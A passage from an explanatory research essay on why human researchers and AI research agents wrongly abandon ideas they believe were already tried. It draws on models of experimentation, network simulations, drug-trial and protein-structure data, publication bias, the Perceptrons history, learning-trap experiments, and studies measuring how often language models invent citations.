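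This result depends on the details of the model. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) identifies an opposing effect, in which a searcher experiments more now because her results may encourage others to experiment later. In the model of Keller and colleagues, a searcher can encourage others only by succeeding, and after a success there is nothing left to learn. Keller and colleagues also find that searchers who take turns in ever smaller steps can together do nearly the efficient amount of experimentation, though too slowly. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, 2019) shows that a broad class of these games has fully efficient equilibria once players can use a wider range of strategies.

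### Can less communication help?

Sharing results can also spread a false belief that began with unlucky results. Zollman (2007) simulated a community choosing between two methods. Everyone knows that method A succeeds half the time. Method B succeeds 50.1% of the time, but the researchers know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each researcher starts with a random belief about which is better, uses the method she thinks is better, and updates on her own results and those of her neighbours in a network. Using A reveals nothing about B, so if everyone switches to A, the community stops learning about B.

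Zollman found that densely connected communities agreed sooner but were more often wrong. One unlucky batch of results can turn everyone in a dense network against B at once. In a sparse network, such results reach only a few people, so somebody is more likely to keep testing B long enough to show that it is better.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with success rates for B of up to 70%, batches of 1 to 6,000 trials, and communities of 4 to 100 researchers. Sparse networks did better only when there were few researchers, small batches and a small difference between the methods. Otherwise, they only slowed learning. The 2016 preprint calls decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation".

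This is a strong objection to general advice that scientists should talk less, but it is weaker for research agents, which sometimes work under these difficult conditions. In Prime Intellect's speedrun, two agents often judged an idea on one noisy run, and their best recipe beat the human baseline by 2%. But the effect also disappears when researchers collect larger batches of data, so running more seeds before abandoning an idea is probably a better remedy than keeping agents apart.

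The kind of information researchers share may matter more than the amount. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates two groups choosing between the phlogiston and oxygen theories of combustion. One group measures the gas absorbed, which both theories predict equally well. The other measures the change in mass, which favours oxygen. When the groups shared only what each theory predicts, the gas group kept favouring phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

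In the cascade model, hearing other people's conclusions does damage because Carol hears only yes or no. Hallgren and colleagues' agents instead pass on a graded measure of support that reflects accumulated evidence. A note to another agent should therefore include how confident the writer is and why. The simulation is only a demonstration with two fixed theories, so it doesn't show how large the benefit would be in real research.

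### Ten searchers or one belief

Searchers can all make the same mistake even without communicating. Suppose each searcher has a 0.5 probability of wrongly dismissing a certain kind of good idea. Ten independent searchers all dismiss it with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Ten copies with one shared belief all dismiss it half the time. In both cases, an average of five of the ten dismiss it, so measuring the error rate of individual agents doesn't reveal the difference. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) therefore focuses on the probability that all the models fail together.

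Most real teams of agents fall somewhere in between. The table gives the probability that every agent misses the idea under four assumptions, all with an individual error rate of 0.5.

| How the errors are related | 1 searcher | 10 searchers | 100 searchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.50 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| Shared for one idea in ten, otherwise independent | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
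| Each idea has its own dismissal rate, spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| One shared belief | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Even a little shared error removes most of the protection that comes from using many searchers. If the searchers share their error on one idea in ten, ten of them miss a good idea about 50 times as often as ten independent searchers would, and adding 90 more barely lowers that rate.

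*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises an argument by Kleinberg and Raghavan that institutions using the same model make perfectly correlated errors. That fits a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. Language models usually sample their answers at random, so two copies can disagree even with identical prompts. The third row of the table therefore describes them better, since the copies share a tendency to dismiss a particular idea but each samples its answer separately.

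Extra samples help a lot when the model is unsure about an idea, but much less when it is confidently wrong. If it dismisses an idea 99% of the time, there is a 90% chance that ten samples all dismiss it, and still a 37% chance that 100 samples all do. Unlike more sampling, different prompts, tools and notes can change the dismissal rate itself. How much they change it in practice is an empirical question that depends on how similar agents' ideas turn out to be.

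Agreement between models doesn't prove that they share a defect. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models may agree more than chance predicts simply because both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. The reason for the agreement doesn't change the chance that a whole team of models misses an idea, but it does affect which remedy might work. Adding a model from another company may help if the error comes from one model's training, but it probably won't if the idea resembles a famous old one so closely that any reader would be misled.

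The earlier theories apply to different degrees when the agents are copies of one AI model. Free riding is the least worrying, since copies that work for the same operator and share a reward have no reason to leave the work to each other. It could become a problem again if each agent has its own budget or competes for credit. Cascades require participants with separate evidence, which copies lack when they judge an idea from memory. Copies that run their own experiments do have separate evidence, but it can be lost to the group if they pass on only their verdicts.

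Zollman's remedy is poorly suited to copies of one agent, because it relies on researchers who start with different beliefs. If ten researchers' starting beliefs are drawn independently and evenly from between 0 and 1, the chance that none of them favours B is again about one in 1,000. If ten copies share a single starting belief drawn the same way, the chance is one half, and in that case nobody tests B, however little the copies communicate.

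Independence also makes it more likely that someone will repeat a failure. Suppose an idea really has failed, and each searcher has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it untried. At least one of ten independent searchers will repeat the failure 65% of the time. Ten copies with a shared belief will do so only 10% of the time, but then all ten repeat it. The expected number of wasted trials is one in both cases, unless the searchers coordinate so that only one of them tests each idea.

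Copies of an agent are easier to correct than people in one respect, because an operator can correct all of them at once by changing a shared prompt or record. The operator can also tell one copy to treat a dismissed idea as untested while the others continue as before. This gives the team the different starting belief it lacked, and requires one trial for each idea chosen.

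## Field studies of human researchers who dropped projects

Researchers who abandon an idea rarely announce it, so most studies of science cover only the projects that survived. The best evidence on dropped projects comes from fields that record a project before anyone knows how it will turn out. Drug companies disclose their clinical trials, structural biologists deposit their results in a shared database before publication, and one American grant program lists every survey experiment it has funded.

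### After a rival's drug fails

*Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) followed 10,639 drug projects in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014, counting each drug for each disease as a separate project. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works in patients. Only about 16% of phase II projects end in approval, so companies have good reason to look for signs that a project will fail.

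Krieger measured how drug companies react when a competitor discontinues a similar project. Two projects share a technology if their drugs act on the same molecule in the body in the same way. When a competitor dropped a project with the same technology and target disease, a company's chance of dropping its project rose by 109% over the next two quarters. The rise was 17% if the competitor's project shared the technology but targeted a different disease. Dropped projects that targeted the same disease with a different technology had no effect on average.

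The 109% rise is from a low base, since companies discontinue only about 1.2% of phase II projects in a typical quarter. At that rate, 2.4% of projects would end within half a year. After the failure of the closest kind of rival, about 5% ended in that time and roughly 19 in 20 continued.

These companies seem to have been reacting to the news, rather than to their own drugs failing from the same flaw at about the same time. The effect was similar among young projects, most of which had probably not finished their own first trial, and exits did not rise in the months before a rival's announcement.

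The pattern is roughly what one would expect from companies that weigh evidence sensibly. Krieger models a company's belief that its drug will work as

p = u × (public evidence) + (1 − u) × (the company's own evidence),

where u is the remaining uncertainty about the project, which falls as the company runs its own tests. A rival's failure changes only the public evidence, so it should matter less to an advanced project. Krieger found no significant reaction to phase II failures among projects that had already reached phase III.

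Other results look more like following the crowd. When a drug that used the same technology as a company's own failed against a different disease, companies with few rivals using that technology became 85% more likely to drop their projects. Companies with many such rivals hardly reacted. Krieger suggests they may have been waiting for more results, or may have taken their rivals' persistence as a sign that the approach was still sound.

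Krieger estimates that learning from competitors' failures explains 129 of the 2,550 drug project terminations in the data and shifted more than $2 billion in research spending. The study cannot show which of those 129 decisions were justified and which were mistaken, because nobody finished testing the drugs.

One of Krieger's examples shows how the record can exaggerate the evidence against an idea. In 2018, Incyte announced that a cancer drug that blocked the enzyme IDO had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing a competitor's failure, and Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another, citing "emerging data on the IDO pathway". Someone who later sees that three companies abandoned IDO drugs may think the approach failed three independent tests, although two of the companies were largely reacting to the same evidence.

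### After a rival publishes first

Unlike a rival's failure, a rival's publication suggests that an idea works, but also that someone else will get most of the credit. Scientists call being beaten to publication getting scooped. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied it in structural biology, where teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require authors to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, which hides it until about the time of publication. Hill and Stein used the deposit and release dates to identify 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which teams had deposited the same or a very similar structure before seeing each other's work.

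Losing such a race rarely ended a project. The winners published 88% of the time, and the losers 2.6 percentage points less often. The losers' papers appeared in lower-ranked journals and received 21% fewer citations, but they still received 44% of the two papers' combined citations.

Teams scooped after depositing a structure had already finished their work, so they had little to gain by dropping it. Hill and Stein also examined 1,778 cases in which a rival published after the losing team had collected its data but before it had deposited a structure. These teams took 1.4 years longer to get from data collection to release than teams scooped after depositing. They more often covered several proteins and put more emphasis on what the protein does. They were also more likely to build their model from a similar known structure, which the winner's publication had just made available.

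This looks like justified learning, since the teams used what the winner had found and moved on to questions that were still open. But the sample includes only teams that eventually deposited something, so the study cannot show how many teams quit after reading the winning paper, or how many of those should have continued.

In these races another team really had been first, so the study doesn't measure how often scientists believe this falsely. It does show that they misjudge the consequences of being second. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine a complete and very promising project, then estimate how likely it was to be scooped before publication and what would happen if a rival's paper then appeared in *Science*. The table compares their average answers with the database. The comparable races are those in which the loser was scooped soon after depositing and at least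 one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

| | Biologists' average answer | Comparable races | All races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a scoop before publication | 27% | 8% | 3% |
| Chance that a scooped project is published | 67% | 98% | 85% |
| Citations lost to a scoop | 59% | 14% | 21% |

The errors in the first and last rows compound. Multiplying the biologists' average answers for the risk of being scooped and the citations lost gives an expected loss of about 16% of a finished project's citations. The same calculation for the comparable races gives about 1%.

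Some of the gap in the first row may come from different definitions of being scooped. The database counts only structures of nearly the same protein, while a biologist may also feel scooped by a paper that overlaps in some other way. The penalty also differed widely between labs. A little-known lab that lost to a prominent one received only 35% of the citations to the two papers, while a prominent lab that lost to a little-known one received 54%.

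It is unclear whether these exaggerated fears make people abandon projects. Only 6% of respondents said they would drop the imaginary project. Fear may instead make them hurry. Kellogg Insight (2025) describes related work by Hill and Stein in which scientists in the most competitive races deposited their findings two months sooner than others, and their results were of lower quality. Nobody has tested whether fear also stops people from starting projects, and projects that never started would not appear in the database.

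### Why failures leave so little trace

Drug companies can react to each other's failures because those failures usually become public, which is not the case in much of science. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 survey experiments run between 2002 and 2012 by Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), an American program. Each proposal had passed peer review and had to include enough participants to detect the effect under study, so the failures were not simply weak studies.

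Researchers published about 60% of the experiments that strongly supported their hypotheses, but only about 20% of those with null results, in which most or all of the hypotheses found no support. Most of this difference arose before submission to a journal, because researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. Among the experiments they did write up, those with strong results were not significantly more likely to be published.

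Franco and colleagues classified detailed emails from 26 researchers who had not written up a null result. Fifteen believed the result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting. Nine had given it a lower priority than other projects. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller convenience samples. Readers of the literature would find those two favorable results but miss the better experiments that produced null results.

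The problem has since shrunk. Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, surveyed people who applied to TESS between late 2012 and early 2018. Among funded researchers with null results, 28% had not written them up, compared with 65% in the earlier period. Funded researchers had published 46% of their null results and 75% of their significant ones. The published version of the study, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, suggests that researchers increasingly recognise the value of null results. The comparison is slightly uneven because Franco and colleagues had a separate category for mixed results, while the later survey asked only whether the result for the main hypothesis was statistically significant.

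Moniz and colleagues also found that journals eventually published 81% of the null results and 82% of the significant results that funded researchers submitted. The researchers who thought their null results unpublishable may have been too pessimistic, like the biologists who feared being scooped. But researchers presumably submit their most convincing null results, so journals might have published a smaller share of the ones they held back.

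Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, offer evidence on the other side. They analysed about 100,000 political science articles from 2010 to 2024 and found that fewer than 2% of those that used statistics reported only null findings in the abstract. This would be hard to explain if researchers wrote up most of their null results and journals treated those the same as positive ones. However, an article with one null and one positive finding does not count toward the 2%, and null results from survey experiments that have passed peer review may be easier to publish than others.

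These publication rates make the lack of a published result weaker evidence that an idea fails. In the earlier worked example, an idea has a 10% chance of working and a trial breaks even at 6.25%. If someone has certainly run a competent test, finding no published result lowers the chance that the idea works to exactly 6.25% at the publication rates Franco and colleagues found, and to just under 6% at the more recent rates. In either case, this is barely enough reason to skip the trial, and in practice the researcher is rarely certain that anyone has run the test.

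Researchers also repeat failures because nobody recorded them. *The state of null results*, an article by the publisher Springer Nature, describes a researcher who planned a whole grant proposal around mice that lacked a particular gene, then learned privately that removing the gene had no visible effect on the embryos. Nobody had published that result. In Springer Nature's survey of 11,069 researchers, *Current practices in sharing null results*, 53% had worked on at least one project that produced mostly or only null results.

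An incomplete published record probably also causes false beliefs that an approach has already been tried. If a colleague says that an approach doesn't work and no paper describes the attempt, other researchers can't look up what the colleague tested or whether the test was any good. None of these studies measures how often this happens.

### What researchers say about why they stopped

Surveys of researchers could show how often someone drops an idea because it seems to have been done already, but most cover other topics. *Why are medical and health-related studies not being published?* (2014) reviewed surveys of investigators who had completed studies without publishing them. The main reasons were lack of time, low priority and fear of rejection by journals. Since these investigators had already run their studies, their answers provide little evidence about ideas that nobody pursued.

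Moniz and colleagues come closer, because they also surveyed applicants whom TESS had turned down. Applicants pursued 324 of the 437 rejected proposals anyway and dropped the other 113. Those who spent more of their working time on research were more likely to continue. The size of their research budget made no measurable difference, perhaps because most of those who went on to collect data used cheap online samples. Moniz and colleagues related the decision to applicants' circumstances, not to their beliefs about earlier work. Some of the 113 may have learned that their idea was old, but it is unknown how many.

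No survey appears to measure how often researchers who dropped a project because it was "already done" were wrong about that. Respondents would have to name the paper or experiment that made them stop, and a specialist would have to compare it with the idea they dropped. Asking only for the reason would not be enough, because respondents who were mistaken would still report that the work had already been done.

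Researchers also make the opposite mistake and continue projects for too long. Perignat and Fleming (2022), in *Sunk-Cost Bias and Knowing When to Terminate a Research Project*, argue that scientists tend to keep working on projects with a minimal chance of success, partly out of optimism and partly because of the effort they have already put in. Discouraging researchers from dropping projects too early could make this worse.

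### *Perceptrons* and the decline of neural networks

In a famous case from the history of AI, researchers came to believe that an approach could not work. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify images. It had a grid of light sensors and several detectors, each connected to some of the sensors. The machine multiplied each detector's output by a weight, added up the results, and answered yes if the total exceeded a threshold. After a wrong answer, a simple rule adjusted the weights. If any set of weights could solve the task, the rule would eventually find one.

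In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT asked which tasks some choice of weights could solve. The simplest task that no weights can solve is exclusive-or, in which the machine should answer yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. Let the inputs have weights a and b, and the threshold be t.

- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so t is at least 0.
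- With one input on, the answer must be yes, so a and b are each greater than t.
- With both inputs on, the total is a + b. This is greater than 2t, and so greater than t, and the machine answers yes when it should answer no.

Minsky and Papert proved much more general results. For example, a perceptron can tell whether the number of active sensors is odd only if at least one detector is connected to every sensor in the grid. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, it needs detectors that cover more and more sensors as the grid grows. A perceptron whose detectors are each connected to only a small part of the grid will fail at both tasks if the grid is large enough, however long it trains.

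All of this concerns machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. Adding a layer solves exclusive-or. One intermediate unit can turn on when at least one input is on, another can turn on when both are, and the output unit can turn on when only the first of these is on. But nobody had a good general method for learning the weights of such a network. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending perceptrons to many layers would be "sterile", but presented this as an intuitive judgment that further research should confirm or reject.

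Many people believed that the book had proved more than this. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) describes an "official interpretation" in which Minsky and Papert's arguments showed that the whole approach had to be abandoned. This interpretation combined a theorem about one-layer machines with an opinion about deeper ones and treated them as a single verdict on neural networks. Research agents' logs can lead to the same mistake when they record a conclusion without the conditions under which it holds.

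The verdict was wrong. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train networks with intermediate layers to solve problems such as exclusive-or. Paul Werbos had already proposed using the method for neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, so the idea did not depend on 17 years of progress in computing.

How much the book contributed to the decline is still disputed. In the simplest account, two prominent scientists published a devastating critique and the field collapsed. Papert made fun of this account in his essay *One AI or Many?*, writing that it gave him a part in "a romantic story", like a fairy tale, about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial.

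Olazaran puts more weight on institutions. In his account, the official interpretation took hold because symbolic AI, the rival approach of programming computers to manipulate explicit symbols and rules, was establishing itself and needed legitimacy. Symbolic AI had its own leaders and funding system. Researchers in the field could read the same proofs quite differently, and people rewrote the official history again after neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

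Funding may have driven researchers away from neural networks as much as the mathematics did. According to Kube-Dojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, a secondary account, Olazaran quotes Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research on how much less his office gave Rosenblatt than ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave to symbolic AI. A young researcher could have chosen symbolic AI for its funding without believing anything false about neural networks. Rosenblatt's death in 1971 also deprived neural network research of its best-known advocate.

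The case shows a false belief about prior art, since nobody had proved what many people thought the book proved. It is less clear how many researchers left because of that belief, or whether they were wrong to leave. In 1970, someone who understood the theorems perfectly could still have reasonably avoided multilayer networks, because there was no good way to train them and computers were slow. Someone who left because they thought the problem was closed would have made a mistake that a correct reading of the book would have fixed.

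The case is also a biased guide to how often this happens. Historians study it because neural networks later succeeded. An approach that researchers wrongly abandoned and never revisited would look the same today as one that deserved to be dropped.

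## Experiments on people who are shown what others have tried

In small-scale experiments, researchers can randomly decide what each participant learns before choosing where to search. Any difference in the search must then come from the information or from chance. Nobody can make this comparison for *Perceptrons*, because it would mean rerunning the 1970s with half of the field reading the book correctly. However, the experimental tasks are artificial. Most participants were students or online workers, nobody had to search a literature, and the information they received was usually true.

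### False information planted on purpose

In the ideal experiment, researchers would tell some people, falsely, that others had tried an idea and failed, and then count how many tried it anyway. *Leading the Herd Astray* comes close, with songs instead of research ideas. In an online music market, 12,207 people could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. The experimenters inverted the songs' true popularity, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs eventually regained their popularity.

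A false report about what other people chose can therefore become true by influencing later choices. But a song takes only a few minutes to try, which probably helped the best songs recover. A research idea may take days of work to evaluate, so a good one would probably recover more slowly. Unpopularity is also a weaker reason to avoid something than a report that it failed.

In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) gave participants a false impression about their own evidence. In the first experiment, 300 people chose between two bags with identical mixes of colored balls, where one color paid money. They first watched 16 draws, supposedly from bags that a computer picked at random, but the experimenters had arranged for 12 to come from one bag and four from the other. Both samples had the same mix of colors, but people tend to associate the bag they see more often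 with the color they see more often, so one bag can seem better.

Participants then chose for themselves. In the first experiment, they could only win money, and the false impression did not last. In the second, they could only lose money or avoid losing it, and both their choices and their estimates of the odds showed signs of a lasting bias. This suggests that a false belief may last longer in someone mainly trying to avoid bad outcomes, such as a researcher worried about wasting a limited budget.

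### Learning traps

A learning trap is a false belief that keeps people from collecting the evidence that would correct it. One example is the hot stove effect, which starts with an unlucky result. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) showed that people can fall into a trap even when luck plays no part.

In one experiment, 101 online participants played beekeepers. The 16 varieties of bee differed in their legs, wings, antennae and body pattern, but only two of these features determined whether a variety was dangerous. For example, a bee might be dangerous if it had both spots and antennae, and friendly otherwise. Harvesting honey from a friendly variety earned two cents, harvesting from a dangerous one lost ten cents, and avoiding a hive earned nothing. One group learned whether a variety was dangerous only if they harvested from it, while the other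 group found out even when they avoided the hive.

Someone stung by a spotted bee with antennae may conclude that all spotted bees are dangerous. This rule seems to work perfectly, because anyone who follows it is never stung again. But they also avoid four of the 12 friendly varieties, so they never learn that those bees are safe.

In a final test after 64 trials, participants who had seen only the results of their own harvests made the right choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the other group. Their choices also fitted an incorrect one-feature rule more closely, even though they had harvested from more hives than the other group in the first 16 trials.

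Later experiments confirmed that the trap is common. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, found that people fell into it despite several interventions that should have helped. Only about 20% of participants learned the correct rule, while about 45% settled for a rule based on one feature. In a study of 75 people, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2024) found that those who focused on fewer features early on were more likely to be trapped.

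The speedrun agents may have made a similar mistake with SOAP. An agent that attributes a failure to the optimizer alone, and not to its combination with an unsuitable learning rate, will avoid the optimizer even at learning rates where it works.

Showing people the results of the choices they did not make helps them escape learning traps. Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021), in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, repeated the bee task with 215 adults. With this full feedback, the odds that a participant used the correct rule instead of a one-feature rule were about four times as high in the final test. A research agent usually can't get such feedback, because the result of an experiment isn't known until someone runs it. The nearest substitute is to test a few of the ideas it has rejected.

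Li and colleagues also tried reversing the payoffs, so that most bees caused a small loss and a few gave a larger gain. Among participants who saw only the results of their own choices, this raised the odds of using the correct rule about eightfold. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to losses attracting attention. A simpler explanation may be that, with the payoffs reversed, someone who follows a one-feature rule approaches too many bees instead of too few, and the losses reveal the mistake. If so, the result shows that excessive optimism is easier to correct, but offers no remedy for wrongly avoiding something.

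### Watching someone who knows better

When a person avoids an option because of a false belief, other people can supply the missing evidence by trying it. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024), in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, tested this by adding a partner to the bee task. Participants first learned alone, and could then see which bees their partner approached but not the outcomes.

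The first experiment paired 176 people, but only seven trapped participants got a partner who knew the correct rule, and one of them escaped. The second experiment had 184 participants and used a computer program as the partner. About a third of the trapped participants who watched a partner follow the correct rule learned it, while none of those who continued alone did.

The third experiment, with 192 participants, also gave people their partner's rule in words, such as "Avoid bees with both antennae and dots on their body." 80% of the trapped participants with a well-informed partner escaped. These percentages come from groups of only 25 people, but the difference between a third and 80% is large.

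A partner with a different false belief could also have helped. If one person avoids all spotted bees and the other avoids all bees with antennae, each approaches some of the friendly bees that the other avoids. Yet under 10% of trapped participants learned the correct rule by watching such a partner, and just over 30% did so when they could also read the partner's rule. More than 15% adopted their partner's false rule instead. Budiono and colleagues suggest that people may have dismissed these partners as incompetent, because the partners avoided half of the bees that the participants knew to be friendly.

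This gives a searcher who is told that an idea "has been tried" a reason to ask under what conditions it failed. The rule "Avoid spotted bees with antennae" implies that spotted bees without antennae may be fine, which a reader would have to work out from a list of avoided bees. But the experiment tested only information that contradicted the participant's false belief. A colleague who shares the belief will avoid the same bees, which makes the belief look better supported.

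### When a decent option is already known

Learning that someone has succeeded can narrow a search more than learning that someone has failed. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) had 180 students search for gems in groups of five. Each round had five mountains, and each mountain hid a topaz (60% probability), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%), in increasing order of value. The students took turns choosing a mountain, saw the gems in all the chosen mountains, and then chose again. Students who chose the same mountain each received the full value of its gem.

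In some rounds, the experimenters revealed the gem in one mountain at the start. Revealing a topaz had no significant effect on exploration or earnings. Revealing a ruby reduced the share of hidden mountains that the group explored by 38.6 percentage points, compared with rounds without information. It also made groups 56% less likely to find a diamond when there was one, and lowered their earnings by about 5%.

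The students had good reason to take the ruby. In one version of the game, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11, and an unknown mountain was worth 4 on average. A student who takes a known ruby twice earns 12. If she alone explores an unknown mountain first, she expects to earn 4 in the first period and 7 in the second, when she can take the better of her find and the ruby, for a total of 11.

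But her discovery would also help the other four students. If nothing is revealed and the students spread out over all five mountains, each expects to earn about 13.0, because the group has a 67% chance of finding a diamond that everyone can share in the second period. If a ruby is revealed and the students still explore the other four mountains, they earn about 13.4 on average. The information therefore helps a group that coordinates, and it does harm only because of free riding.

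Competition also weakened the effect. When only the first three students to choose a mountain could profit from it, revealing a ruby reduced exploration by about 20 percentage points. When only one student could profit from each mountain, revealing a ruby had no significant effect.

Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. If scientists had found a moderately promising gene for a disease before 2000, they were 16 percentage points less likely to make a major breakthrough afterwards than if all the early candidates had looked weak. Such a finding delayed a breakthrough by an average of 2.8 years. This makes it less likely that the laboratory effect occurred only because students were playing an unfamiliar game.

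The topaz result is reassuring about true reports of failure, which only removed one bad option from the search. A false report would be more harmful. If a mountain labelled as a topaz really hid a diamond, a group that would otherwise explore all five mountains would skip it, and its chance of finding a diamond would fall from 100% to 59%. The gems were also independent of each other, so a topaz in one mountain gave no information about the next. In research, people often take one failure as evidence against a whole family of ideas, so a false report could discourage much more exploration than it would here.

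### A contest with open and secret solutions

Seeing other people's work can improve results even while it narrows the search. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran a two-week contest on TopCoder, a platform for programming competitions. It drew 733 professionals and students from 69 countries. Their task, a real problem from Harvard Medical School, was to write a program that would identify, as quickly and accurately as possible, the gene segments making up a genetic sequence. An automatic system scored every submission.

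Boudreau and Lakhani randomly divided the entrants into three groups of similar skill. Entrants in the first group could see only each other's scores. Those in the second could also read the code of every submission as soon as it arrived. The third group kept its code private for a week and then shared it. Three experts classified the submissions by which of ten basic techniques they used, and counted each combination as a separate approach.

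| | Secret | Secret, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a solution | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score needed for the top quarter | 24 | 39 | 38 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open group produced the best solution, though its median score was slightly lower than the secret group's. It tried fewer approaches, and its submissions were more concentrated on a few of them. Some of this drop in variety probably came from people doing less work. The prizes may also have contributed, because half of the open group's prize money went to people whose code the winners had reused.

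Openness worked well here partly because reports of earlier attempts came with working code and an exact score. A contestant could see how well an approach had done and improve on it without trusting anyone's verdict. The problem also rewarded gradual improvement. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that the open group's better performance may not generalise, and that openness could lock people into an inferior approach on other problems.

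The group that started in secret had the highest median, which might suggest that people should work independently before they share. But only one group worked under each set of rules, so a lucky early submission that everyone copied could have changed the result. The contest is stronger evidence that openness changes how people search than it is that any one set of rules is best.

### Examples that are hard to forget

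Knowing one solution can limit what other solutions people think of, even if they have no incentive to copy it. Psychologists call this design fixation, a term from David Jansson and Steven Smith's 1991 experiments with engineering students and professional designers. Participants who saw an example before they started designing were more likely to reuse its features, including its flaws, than those who did not see it. In one task they did so even though the instructions had ruled out some of those features.

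A false solution can have a similar effect even when people know it is wrong. Goldsmiths' *Magic trick study* describes an experiment in which 120 volunteers watched a magician place the queen of clubs on a pack of cards and then produce it from his back pocket. In one version, he moved his hand as if secretly carrying the card to the pocket. In another, he made the same gesture but then opened his hand to show it was empty. In the third, he kept his hand visibly open throughout. People who were shown the false solution were less likely to find an easy alternative explanation, even after they had seen that the false one was impossible.

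Telling a searcher that an approach has failed may therefore hinder the search even when the report is true, because the failed approach stays in mind and makes others harder to think of. Falsely believing that an approach has been tried is a different problem. The volunteers had correctly ruled out one solution but had trouble thinking of another, so correcting their beliefs about what had been tried would not have helped.

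People may also stop thinking about a problem when they know that someone else has the answer. In the four experiments of *On the prospect of knowing* (Risko, Huh and colleagues, 2017), university students worked on anagrams with several solutions. Some knew that they would see the answers after giving up, which could make them give up sooner. That is sensible for someone who only wants the answer. A researcher who wrongly believes that a solution has been published may give up just as readily, but there is no published answer for her to find. She may discover her mistake if she looks for the paper, but probably not if she moves straight on to another problem.

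## Tests of what language models remember about the literature

Where a person would search in vain for a paper that doesn't exist, a language model that answers from memory can make one up.

A language model writes its answer by repeatedly choosing words that plausibly continue the text so far. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the text calls for a reference, the model combines author names, title words and conference names that often occur together in the field and arranges them in the usual format, rather than looking a reference up. The result may be a real paper or an invented one, and both look equally convincing.

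The model can also attribute a result to a real paper that doesn't contain it, which makes a new idea look old, just as an invented paper does. Or it can omit a paper that it rarely saw in training, so that a published idea looks new. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a finding by Niimi that models recall a paper's details more accurately the more often it is cited. A model's memory is therefore least reliable for rarely cited papers, one of which may already contain the researcher's idea.

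### How many recalled references are real

In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. Newer models still invent many references when they can't search. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Naser asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and checked the answers against three databases. The share of invented references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are slightly too high, because a web search found that 8 of 75 references counted as invented were real. Most of the ten models were small or cheap, so the best current models may do better.

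The real references were mostly to famous work. Depending on the model, the median one had between 359 and 1,133 citations.

Naser also asked the models about the same topics without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. A research agent that asks a model only whether an idea is new may therefore get an answer that cites no papers it could check.

Web search helps a lot, but it helps some systems more than others. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that models gave as sources. It counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy of it. Google's deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, did worst. The paper suggests that such agents may blend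 the addresses of pages they have read into new ones.

A much better result comes from AAAI-26, an AI conference that gave each of its 22,977 submissions one AI-written review. The system used GPT-5 with web search and had it criticise its own draft. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of the references in 100 of these reviews. One reference gave the wrong conference, and none cited an invented paper.

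| Study | Systems | Sample | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naser | 10 models, no search | 69,557 references in four fields | 11–57% |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models asked for references | 375,440 references in 40 areas of computer science | 14–95% |
| Rao and colleagues | 8 models with search | 7,839 web addresses | 3–9% |
| Rao and colleagues | 2 deep research agents | 15,430 web addresses | 3.5% (OpenAI) and 13.3% (Google) |
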